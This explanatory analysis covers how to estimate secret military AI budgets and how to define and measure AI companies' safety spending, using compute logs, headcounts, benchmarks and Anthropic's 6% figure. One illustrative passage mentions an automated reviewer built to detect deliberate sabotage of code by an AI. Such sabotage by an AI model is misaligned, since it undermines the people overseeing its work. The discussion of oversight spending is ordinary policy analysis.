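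The United States publishes two totals for intelligence spending each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for agencies such as the CIA, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence work that supports the armed forces. In fiscal year 2024 they received $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, or $106.3 billion together. The government does not publish how much of this went to AI. Most of the $106.3 billion is already in the defence budget, so adding the full amount to total defence spending would count most of it twice.

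Company filings can confirm that secret spending exists and sometimes set a minimum for one supplier, but they can't give a total. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, reported $1.2 billion of revenue from the US government in 2024. That figure includes sales to civilian agencies, and the company doesn't say how much of its work is secret. Lockheed Martin told investors in July 2025 that it had lost $950 million on a classified aircraft programme, but not what it was building or whether the programme used AI.

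### Bounding what can't be counted

When only a total is public, an analyst can multiply it by a low and a high guess at AI's share:

lowest estimate = known total × low AI share

highest estimate = known total × high AI share

A reasonable low estimate of AI's share of American intelligence spending in 2024 is 1%. In the 2027 defence request, AI and joint command, excluding the infrastructure plan, make up $12.5 billion of $1,450 billion, or 0.9%. Intelligence agencies probably use AI more than the armed forces as a whole, since much of their work is sorting images and intercepted messages. The high estimate of 10% is a judgement with little evidence behind it. These shares give a range of $1.1 billion to $10.6 billion.

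The highest figure is ten times the lowest even though the total is known exactly. If the total were also uncertain, say between $80 billion and $120 billion, the estimates would range from $0.8 billion to $12 billion, a factor of 15.

The evidence does not justify publishing only the midpoint, $5.9 billion, because it does not make that figure more likely than $3 billion. The midpoint depends mostly on the high share, which is the weaker guess. Raising that share from 10% to 20% would nearly double the midpoint to $11.2 billion, even with no new information about actual spending. Another possible midpoint is the geometric mean, which suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of several, and it is $3.4 billion.

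A series of midpoints is even worse. If the analyst uses the same shares each year, the series rises and falls in proportion to the intelligence budget and contains no information about AI. The range has the same defect, but its width makes readers less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

### China and other countries

Some governments announce a figure for military AI. France planned about €2 billion for it in its military spending law for 2024 to 2030, an average of €286 million a year. Actual spending may differ, and France may define AI differently from the United States. Russia keeps roughly 30% of its federal budget secret, so an analyst who multiplies total spending by an assumed AI share would be starting from an uncertain total.

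China publishes a defence budget but no figure for military AI, so outsiders have relied mainly on notices in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, invite bids or announce winners. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from April to November 2020. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems.

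Estimating annual spending from a few hundred contract notices requires several assumptions. Suppose an analyst finds 400 AI contracts over eight months, and 150 of them list prices, which total $90 million, an average of $0.6 million per contract.

| Step | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with prices | 90 | 90 | None |
| Add the 250 without prices | 240 | 540 | They cost the same on average, or three times as much |
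| Scale from eight months to a year | 360 | 810 | Buying is even through the year |
| Allow for unpublished contracts | 720 | 4,050 | The notices cover half of spending, or a fifth |

Only $90 million of the result comes from observed prices. The coverage assumption has the largest effect, and it can't be tested against the notices because the contracts they omit are the secret ones. Those probably include the most advanced weapons, so they may be larger than the published contracts and different in kind. If the PLA stopped publishing half its notices, an analyst who kept the same coverage assumption would report a 50% cut in spending. Categorizing the notices raises the same problems as categorizing civilian contracts.

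China's defence budget provides a separate check. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China's real military spending was $330–450 billion that year, 40% to 90% above the announced budget. China's 2019 white paper reported that equipment made up 41% of its defence spending in 2017. If that share still held in 2024, and AI made up between 1% and 5% of equipment spending (both percentages are guesses), the PLA spent between $1.4 billion and $9.2 billion on AI equipment that year. The 2021 estimate falls near the bottom of this range, probably because it is older and based on public notices.

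The $1.6 billion estimate for China is almost twice the $841 million that the Pentagon requested for AI in 2021, but this does not show that China was spending more. The Chinese estimate is meant to cover the whole of the PLA, while the American figure covers one office and a selection of other projects.

### When a civilian purchase serves the armed forces

Procurement notices also miss how much the PLA benefits from products developed for civilian buyers. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian companies, universities and infrastructure are meant to support the armed forces. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, also at Georgetown, studied 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the suppliers that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies can develop a product for civilian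 customers and sell it to the PLA for much less than it cost to develop.

Suppose a city spends 5 billion yuan on a computing centre, and the armed forces use a tenth of its capacity. An analyst who allocates spending by use would count 500 million yuan as military and subtract it from the civilian total, while one who allocates it by who paid would count none of it as military. Counting the full 5 billion because the armed forces could take over the centre in a war would measure military potential, not spending. Chinese guidance funds raise the same difficulty when they invest in companies that sell to both military and civilian customers.

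Conversely, military buyers sometimes purchase software for civilian uses, as when a military hospital buys software for reading X-rays. An analyst studying weapons spending should exclude that purchase, while one studying the defence budget should include it. The same rule applies to American figures, since the Pentagon also runs hospitals and buys ordinary office software.

### Whether to publish such estimates

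Some analysts would rather publish nothing than a range as wide as $1.4 billion to $9.2 billion. They reasonably worry that others will misuse it. A newspaper may print only the top figure, and an official seeking a larger budget may quote it as evidence that a rival is ahead. Once a number has appeared in a few reports, later writers tend to cite it without its assumptions.

Readers will use the total even if it leaves out the estimate. If a table of national AI spending has no military entry for China, anyone who adds up the columns treats the missing amount as zero, even though the procurement notices rule that out. The omission also favours secretive governments, because a country that publishes its military AI budget will appear to spend more than one that hides it.

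The second argument is stronger, provided the estimate stays in its own column with its assumptions beside it. The range supports the claim that the PLA spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, and it makes a figure of $50 billion implausible unless AI accounts for more than a quarter of all equipment spending. It can't show whether spending rose by 10% last year. It also can't show whether China spends less than the United States, because adjusting for China's lower prices could push the top of the range above the $12.5 billion in the American request for 2027.

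When an analyst has no credible total to multiply, as with a country that keeps its whole defence budget secret, they should enter "not estimated". They should also label the national total "excluding military spending" so that readers don't mistake it for a complete count.

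## Deciding what counts as safety spending

Measuring how much AI spending goes to safety requires a separate definition of safety spending, because much of what AI companies do is only partly meant to prevent harm. The choice of definition usually changes the result more than any accounting choice does.

### One company under four rules

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a year on eight activities that somebody might call safety. Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Misuse classifiers are smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Content moderation means finding and removing illegal or abusive material, often with human reviewers. The other four are training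 a model to follow instructions, information security, policy staff and legal compliance.

An analyst could count an activity as safety if:

- the company describes its main purpose as reducing harm from AI (the purpose rule)
- a safety team does the work (the team rule)
- it doesn't make models more able (the capability rule)
- the company would not have paid for it for commercial reasons alone (the commercial rule).

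The costs and answers in this table are invented but plausible.

| Activity | Cost ($ million) | Purpose | Team | Capability | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model to follow instructions | 400 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse classifiers | 150 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information security | 200 | No | No | Yes | No |
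| Content moderation | 80 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Policy staff | 30 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Legal compliance | 70 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Counted as safety | | 730 | 220 | 600 | 70 |

The largest total is more than ten times the smallest, even though the company's invoices and payroll are the same in every column. Accounting choices rarely matter this much once an analyst has fixed the year and the stage at which to count the money. In the earlier example of idle chips, customers' share of compute ranged from 25% to 40% depending on the rule, a factor of 1.6.

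Counting instruction-following training as safety spending adds $400 million, more than half of the largest total. Several other answers in the table are open to dispute. If the company described information security as protection against thieves who would misuse its models, the total under the purpose rule would rise to $930 million. Interpretability fails the capability rule if engineers use it to work out why a training run went wrong, as do dangerous-capability tests if the company later trains models on the test tasks.

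### What speaks for and against each rule

The purpose of a project is known when the company spends the money, whereas its effects may take years to appear. An outsider can also compare a stated purpose with a description of the project. But if safety spending wins praise or satisfies a regulator, a company can rewrite a project's description without changing the work. Such relabeling isn't necessarily dishonest, since a researcher who improves a model's ability to follow instructions may sincerely regard that as safety work.

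The team rule is the easiest to apply, because payroll records show who works where and a company's computing logs usually show who started a job. But if a company moves 50 of its 150 safety researchers into product teams and they carry on with the same projects, its measured safety headcount falls by a third. The rule therefore undercounts safety work at companies that spread it across their product teams, which may be a better way to organise it. It also counts everything a safety team does, including the weeks it spends helping with a product launch.

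People who ask whether safety research is keeping up with AI progress will probably prefer the capability rule, because work that advances both does less to close the gap. Relabelling a project doesn't change its effect on capabilities, but that effect can be hard to predict. Learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like, came partly from safety researchers and then became a standard step in building chatbots. The capability rule also only excludes capabilities work, so a second rule is needed to separate safety spending from other spending that doesn't make models more capable, such as pay for lawyers and cleaners.

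Only the commercial rule measures what a company does beyond what the market already rewards, which is what a regulator deciding whether to intervene wants to know. Suppose the company spends $150 million on misuse classifiers, and a similar company that makes no safety claims spends $60 million. Its additional safety spending is about $90 million, which is more accurate than the "No" in the table. But suitable comparison companies are scarce, and it is hard to verify a company's own account of what it would have done for commercial reasons alone. The rule can also give a perverse result. If customers started to insist on dangerous-capability tests, the company would have a commercial reason to pay for them, and its measured safety spending would fall by $30 million even though it ran the same tests.

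For a regular statistic, the purpose rule is the best starting point, provided there is a written definition and someone outside the company checks the classifications. The capability and commercial rules require too much guesswork to determine the total, but they are useful for dividing it up.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* why benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, cannot easily settle doubtful cases under the capability rule. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used the weighted combination that differed most between models as a general capability score. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.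 A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
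| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks in the table correlate with general capability about as strongly as ordinary capability tests do. A larger model will probably score better on TruthfulQA even if the company that trains it spends nothing on safety. An improved score is therefore weak evidence that safety spending achieved anything. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

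These correlations compare finished models, so they can't show the effect of a particular project. They also depend on the choice of measure. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that one common calibration measure had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy in chat models, while another had 95.5%. A company could call the same calibration project safety or capabilities work depending on which measure it reported.

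Training models to satisfy human preferences is the most expensive activity whose status as safety spending is disputed. Those who count it as safety spending distinguish what a model can do from how easily people can direct it, and regard only the second as alignment. Critics reply that people prefer clever assistants, so training on their preferences makes models cleverer. Ren and colleagues consider such arguments unreliable without measurements, and their results for MT-Bench support the critics. But a model that ignores instructions is plainly less safe, so at least part of the cost is relevant to safety.

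Later work has strengthened the doubts about the benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmarks intended to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. For example, rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that companies releasing commercial models often report no bias benchmark other than BBQ.

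The findings are similar for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across all the models it covers, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds almost no relation between completing few harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour. A model can score well on one kind of agent safety and badly on another, so "agent safety" is too vague a label for a budget line.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that extra safety training made agents much less vulnerable than their general capability alone would predict, so at least some safety work achieves something that capabilities work doesn't. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that knowledge of chemistry helps both a tutor and someone who wants to cause harm, and that GPT-5 might be judged less safe than the much weaker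 GPT-2 because it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 can't.

A better test for a single project is to train the same model with and without the new method and compare the two versions on safety and capability. If the method cuts harmful answers from 20% to 5% and leaves the capability score unchanged, it passes the capability rule. Training both versions is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest, and results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

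### Definitions written to limit capabilities work

Two proposals from November 2026 define capabilities work rather than safety work. Their aim is "pacing", which means slowing AI development by limiting how much compute companies use to improve their models.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that could support legislation or voluntary commitments. They set three requirements:

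- Substantially restricting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should still hold if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- Reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions from capabilities work include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing either or both if these prove too hard to judge.

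They also consider it much more acceptable to classify harmless work as capabilities than to miss real capabilities work. This is sensible for a limit on compute, because a misclassified safety project loses some compute, but a loophole could let a company continue its main research under another name.

They treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for pacing but not for measuring spending. A hundred policy staff and theorists at $400,000 each cost $40 million a year and use almost no compute. The same is true of much of the theoretical work of deciding what researchers should aim for and how to measure it, which *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) calls conceptual alignment research.

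Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that counts compute as capabilities compute if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. In their invented example of a company's disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to non-capabilities R&D and 4% to safeguard classifiers.

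Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. They define capabilities compute as having "any" positive effect on capabilities, but non-capabilities R&D as having "minimal" effects on them. A project that slightly improves capabilities fits both definitions. Somebody would have to set a threshold, and a company would have a strong interest in where it was set.

Suppose a company uses 60 of every 100 chip-hours for pure capabilities work, 6 for dual-purpose safety work, 4 for safety work that has no effect on capabilities, and the other 30 mostly to serve customers. The purpose rule counts 10 chip-hours as safety, and Dean and Larsen's rule counts 4. The difference matters more if capabilities work is capped. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the blog version of the proposal, considers a cap of 15% of compute. Under their rule, the dual-purpose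 work would take up 6 of the 15 chip-hours allowed for work that improves capabilities, and the company would be tempted to cut it first.

Some of that work may be badly needed, such as scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than the people checking them. Supporters think nobody can control very advanced AI without it, while critics see it as ordinary capabilities research for a later stage. Common benchmarks don't distinguish it from capabilities research. The strict rule would treat nearly all scalable oversight research as capabilities work.

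Dual-purpose work also complicates promises to spend a fixed share on safety. In Gan's simulations, a company loses little by committing to a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

Both definitions are useful for limiting capabilities work, but they measure safety work poorly. Under the strict rule, a fall in reported safety compute could mean only that researchers had found a commercial use for a safety method. Larsen and Dean equate non-capabilities R&D with safety research, but an experiment on which chatbot tone customers prefer may advance neither capabilities nor safety.

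### The nanotechnology precedent

Government auditors have re-examined a similar safety figure for nanotechnology. In fiscal year 2006, the US programme that coordinates nanotechnology research reported that federal agencies had spent $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety risks, or 3% of the roughly $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology research. The programme counted a project as safety spending if its primary purpose was to understand and address the technology's potential risks.

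GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) covers the five agencies responsible for 96% of this safety funding. The auditors read abstracts, grant applications and other documents for all 119 projects the agencies reported. When a classification looked doubtful, they discussed it with agency officials and changed their judgement if the agency could support its case.

| Agency | Projects reported as safety | $ million | Projects not primarily safety | $ million |
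|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 66 | 21.1 | 20 | 6.4 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | 4.3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| National Institutes of Health | 18 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 37.0 | 22 | 6.5 |

About 18% of the money was not primarily for safety research. Nearly all of this misclassified money was in the figures from the National Science Foundation, which had the broadest mission. It made up 30% of what the foundation had reported.

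Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, for example with better water filters and toxic gas sensors. They used the technology to make something else safer, but did not study whether the technology itself was safe. The two are easy to confuse in AI as well. A model that predicts floods or finds flaws in banking software may prevent a lot of harm, but funding it doesn't count as spending on the safety of AI.

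GAO attributed most of the errors to the reporting system. The programme dropped its category for environmental improvement in 2005, and agencies then put ongoing projects under safety because no other category fitted better. Agencies also had no guidance on dividing a project's cost between categories, and only the National Science Foundation divided its costs this way.

The total also left out relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration had used its operating funds for 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials, including research on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. Research on drug delivery produced information about toxicity but wasn't counted because its main purpose was medical. The true figure could therefore have been higher or lower than $30.5 million, the amount left after removing the 22 projects.

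GAO recommended better guidance, and the White House science office generally agreed. In a later review, GAO found that reported safety funding had risen from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, but that 18% of the 2010 projects it examined were still not clearly about safety risks. GAO again criticised the lack of detailed guidance.

An error of 18% is small beside the tenfold differences in the earlier table. Once everyone uses the same written definition, misclassification seems to be a much smaller problem than the choice of definition. But AI companies may well classify their spending less accurately than the nanotechnology agencies did, because they don't publish an abstract for every project and have more to gain from a high safety figure.

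### Reporting four tiers

Since no single rule suits every reader, companies and analysts should report safety spending in tiers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests separate classes for AI R&D, safety R&D and serving outside users. That is a useful minimum, but it forces dual-purpose work into one of the two research classes. Four tiers for safety-related work would avoid this. For the company in the first table, they look like this:

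| Tier | What belongs in it | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | Interpretability, dangerous-capability tests | 70 |
| Dual-purpose work | Training a model to follow instructions | 400 |
| Safeguards | Misuse classifiers, content moderation | 230 |
| Compliance and security | Information security, legal compliance, policy staff | 300 |

A funder looking for neglected research can use the $70 million figure. A legislator worried about criminals misusing chatbots may care more about the $230 million. Readers who think instruction-following is central to safety can add the $400 million, and others will be able to see that they included it.

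Companies would still have an incentive to move dual-purpose projects into the dedicated tier, but the disputes would be about particular projects rather than the meaning of safety. The greater risk is that a company adds the tiers together and announces $1 billion of safety spending in a press release. Publishing the table without a total would help, as would describing the largest projects in each tier so that outsiders can reclassify them.

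The tier should depend on the activity, not on the reason for paying for it. If a new law requires dangerous-capability tests, they should stay in the dedicated tier with a note that they are now compulsory. Otherwise the law would appear to reduce safety research.

### Splitting mixed projects

Some projects belong in more than one tier, or are only partly about safety. Suppose a company spends $10 million on an automated reviewer that checks AI-written code for ordinary bugs and for deliberate sabotage by the AI. Half of the staff time goes to detecting sabotage. A reviewer that checked only for ordinary bugs would have cost $7 million.

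| Splitting rule | Counted as safety ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Main purpose, if that is sabotage | 10 |
| Main purpose, if that is ordinary bugs | 0 |
| Share of staff time | 5 |
| Extra cost of the safety part | 3 |

The main-purpose rule is simple, and its errors may partly cancel out over hundreds of small projects. It works badly when one training run costs more than all the other projects together. Staff time is easy to record but can be a poor guide to compute. The extra-cost rule best measures how much the company paid for safety, but it needs a credible estimate of what the project would have cost without the safety part.

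A practical rule is to split a project's cost only if the company recorded the parts separately while the work was under way. Otherwise, the whole cost belongs in the dual-purpose tier, because a percentage chosen at the end of the year is too easy to adjust. Whatever the rule, the parts must add up to the project's total cost. Officials in the nanotechnology programme gave agencies no guidance on splitting costs, but insisted that nobody report the same dollar twice.

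### Checking that classifiers agree

A definition is of little use if two careful people apply it differently. The simplest check is to have them classify the same projects independently. However, the percentage of matching answers can overstate how well the definition works, because most projects at an AI company are obviously not safety work.

Suppose two reviewers each classify 100 projects, and each labels 10 of them as safety. They agree on only 4 of these. They also agree that 84 projects are not safety, so they match on 88 out of 100, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked 10 projects at random would match on about 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

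kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.33 is poor. The totals don't show this disagreement, because each reviewer counted 10 projects as safety. If each project cost $1 million, an honest estimate of safety spending would be a range from $4 million, for the projects both reviewers counted, to $16 million, for those that at least one counted.

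Kappa gives every project equal weight, whatever its budget, so an analyst should also work out how much money the disagreements involve, as with government grants. It makes sense to discuss the largest disputed projects, clarify the written rules and then test the rules on a new sample, since the reviewers will already know the answers for the old one.

Dean and Larsen suggest using both AI and people to classify a company's computing jobs. Agreement between two runs of the same AI model proves little, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes. It is more useful to compare the model's classifications with a person's. When the rules change, somebody should classify at least one year's projects under both versions. The nanotechnology programme changed its categories in 2005, and without a year classified both ways, a reader can't tell new safety research from old projects under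 a new heading.

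## Measuring safety spending inside companies

A company that has defined safety work can apply the definition to its computing logs, its staff or its publications. Computing logs usually give the best evidence, because compute is the largest cost at a leading lab and the logs record how much each computing job used. Outsiders rarely see these logs, so they count people or papers instead, or quote what the company has promised to spend.

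### What a compute log records

Large computing clusters normally keep a record of who started each job, which chips it used and for how long. Dean and Larsen want companies to collect these records in one database, measured in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one AI chip). One entry in their example is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours, listed with the user, the type of chip, the model and the training script. Other entries cover customers' requests, the company's own use of its models, and monitoring. Someone then has to decide which research jobs were for capabilities. With safety jobs identified in the same way, the share is simple to calculate:

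safety share of research compute = chip-hours for safety research ÷ chip-hours for all research

Chip-hours need weighting by chip speed because newer chips do more work in an hour. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on old chips, and everyone else uses 900 hours on new chips that are three times as fast. Safety research accounts for 10% of the hours but only 3.6% of the processing.

Logs record who ran a job more reliably than why, so sorting jobs by team has the same problems as the team rule. Safety researchers also often study models that others trained. An interpretability team might use a few thousand chip-hours to study a model that took millions to train, and the training counts as capabilities work. That seems right if the company would have trained the model anyway, but it means a small safety share can support a lot of research.

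Compute still has an advantage over the alternatives because an auditor can check the logs against cloud bills for missing hours. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### Anthropic's estimate for July 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures: how the company allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents.

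According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic left work that also advanced capabilities out of its safety figure, along with the compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company calls the figure conservative because of these exclusions. Its approach is close to the strict rule that Dean and Larsen proposed two months later.

Leaving out either dual-purpose safety work or safeguard classifiers could omit a large share of safety compute. If a company spends 70 chip-hours on research, including 6 on dual-purpose safety work and 4 on other safety work, safety's share is 6% under Anthropic's rule and 14% if the dual-purpose work counts. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, non-capabilities work gets about 6% of research compute and safeguard classifiers use the same amount, so counting the classifiers would double such a company's safety compute total.

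Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute that goes to safety doesn't measure the whole effort. That is fair, because the effort also includes people and ideas, but it is a weaker defence of a low share if safety researchers can't get the chips for experiments they want to run.

The same publication describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped sort about 15,000 research tasks from July into categories to measure AI's role in research. The task counts aren't a substitute for measuring compute, since one training run may use more compute than thousands of small tasks.

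News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. The second reading fits better with one use Anthropic discussed for such figures, which is limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. The 6% safety figure is the same under both readings.

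### Why eight days can't stand for a year

Eight days are about 2% of a year, and a lab's use of compute is uneven. It may spend months on one large training run and then a few weeks testing the result. In this invented year, safety's share varies a great deal from week to week:

| Kind of week | Number of weeks | Research compute per week | Safety compute per week | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
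| Ordinary | 26 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Large training run | 20 | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Testing a finished model | 6 | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Whole year | 52 | 6,080 in total | 348 in total | 5.7% |

A company that published the figure for one of the testing weeks would accurately report a share more than two and a half times its yearly one. It could also wait to see the results before choosing which week to publish. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and 6% would be an odd figure to pick for publicity, but a fixed reporting calendar would rule out this kind of selection.

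Anthropic's compute bill was also growing very fast, so a share from mid-July may not hold for March or November. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if labs agree to slow down.

One firm's figure is weak evidence about the others. Anthropic calls the measures prototypes and acknowledges that comparisons between labs would need a common method and independent checks. By early December 2026, no other leading lab appeared to have published a comparable share. In November, Lifland was still calling for companies to start reporting regularly how they use their compute.

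### Converting the 6% to money

An outsider can turn the share into dollars with three numbers:

safety compute spending = compute expense × research's share of it × safety's share of research

Anthropic's accounts give $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. They don't give research's exact share, so this illustration uses 50% and 80%:

low: $8.945 billion × 0.50 × 0.06 = $0.27 billion

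high: $8.945 billion × 0.80 × 0.06 = $0.43 billion

The calculation applies shares from July to spending from January to June. Using spending from the first nine months avoids that mismatch, because the period includes July. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over those nine months, and the same shares give $0.56–0.90 billion. This estimate still assumes that shares measured over eight days held for all nine months.

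"About 6%" could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, so rounding could also widen the half-year range slightly, to $0.25–0.47 billion. The type of chip could matter more. If the 6% is a share of chip-hours and safety researchers mostly use older chips that cost half as much per hour, safety accounts for only about 3% of the money.

The estimate for safety research compute excludes salaries and safeguards. If Anthropic had 300 safety researchers who each cost $600,000 a year, including shares, their pay would add $90 million over six months. If safeguards took 4% of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, they would add $360 million. The total would then be $700–900 million, at least twice the figure for safety research compute alone. Both additions are guesses, so Anthropic's disclosures support only the conclusion that it probably spent a few hundred million dollars on compute for dedicated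 safety research in six months.

### Counting people

An analyst can count a company's safety staff without the company's help by collecting names from professional networking sites, company web pages and the author lists of papers, then deciding who works on safety. Dividing that count by the number of employees or researchers gives the share who work on safety.

The best-known recent attempt is a columnist's count from March 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) writes that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred at most. Olson calls the count a rough estimate and concludes that investment in safety roles looks negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems.

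The order of magnitude is plausible, but the comparison counts only staff for safety while including compute for everything else. At $600,000 each, 300 safety employees cost $180 million a year. Anthropic alone probably spent more than that on compute for safety research in half a year, if its July share is at all typical. A fairer comparison would either include the safety teams' compute or exclude everyone else's.

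Safety staff are hard to count by job title. Many labs call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. A "trust and safety" employee may be moderating content, and a "research scientist" may work entirely on interpretability. People also leave online profiles unchanged for months after they switch teams.

Employees who split their time between safety and other work are harder still to count. Suppose a company has 40 full-time safety researchers and 200 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. It has 40 safety staff if only the full-time researchers count, 60 in full-time equivalents, and 240 if everyone who does any safety work counts. The safety share of staff depends just as much on the total used for comparison. Sixty people are 10% of a research department of 600 but 1.2% of a company of 5,000.

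A named team is easier to count but can be a small part of a company's safety staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, had about 25 members left when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Counting only this team would have missed the people working on ChatGPT's safety. It would also have shown OpenAI's safety staff falling to zero that month, although OpenAI was moving the team's members to other jobs within the company.

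### Why staff and compute shares differ

A staff share treats every researcher as equal. Compute is anything but equal, because the few people who run the largest training jobs use far more of it than everyone else. If a fraction *s* of researchers work on safety, and each uses *r* times as much compute as a colleague in another field, then

safety's share of compute = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

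With 20% of researchers in safety, each using a quarter as much compute as other researchers, the share is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%. That happens to match Anthropic's figure, but so do many other combinations:

| Compute per safety researcher, relative to others | Staff share that gives 6% of compute |
|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 39% |

A lab could report that 40% of its researchers work on safety while an analyst reports that safety gets 6% of its compute, and both could be correct. The gap can be harmless, for example if the safety researchers mostly do theory and need little compute, or it can mean that the company gives them too little. Data on the compute requests that managers turned down would help distinguish these cases, but few companies publish it.

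Safety's share of total research spending falls between its share of spending on researchers and its share of spending on compute. If a lab spends $1 billion on researchers and $5 billion on research compute, and safety gets 20% of the first and 6% of the second, the lab spends $500 million on safety research, or about 8% of the $6 billion total. This is close to the compute share because most of the money goes to compute.

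### Counting publications

An analyst can list everything a company published in a year, classify each item and work out the share about safety. Papers are public and dated, so anyone can repeat the count. The result is hard to interpret because companies decide what to publish. Labs keep many of their methods for training better models secret, while safety papers give less away and improve the company's reputation.

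Suppose a lab completes 50 safety projects and 450 capabilities projects, and publishes 40 safety papers and 60 capabilities papers from them. Safety is 10% of its research but 40% of its papers. If the lab becomes more secretive the next year and publishes 40 safety papers but only 20 capabilities papers, safety's share of its papers rises to 67% even though its research hasn't changed.

The cost of producing a paper also varies, from the time of two people with a laptop to a training run that can cost millions of dollars. A count of papers is therefore a poor basis for estimating spending.

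Companies' own labels don't solve the classification problem. In November 2026, the three newest items in the *Safety* section of OpenAI's news site were a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI had filed as a product, and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers. All three have some connection with safety, but a funder measuring how much alignment research the company does would probably count none of them.

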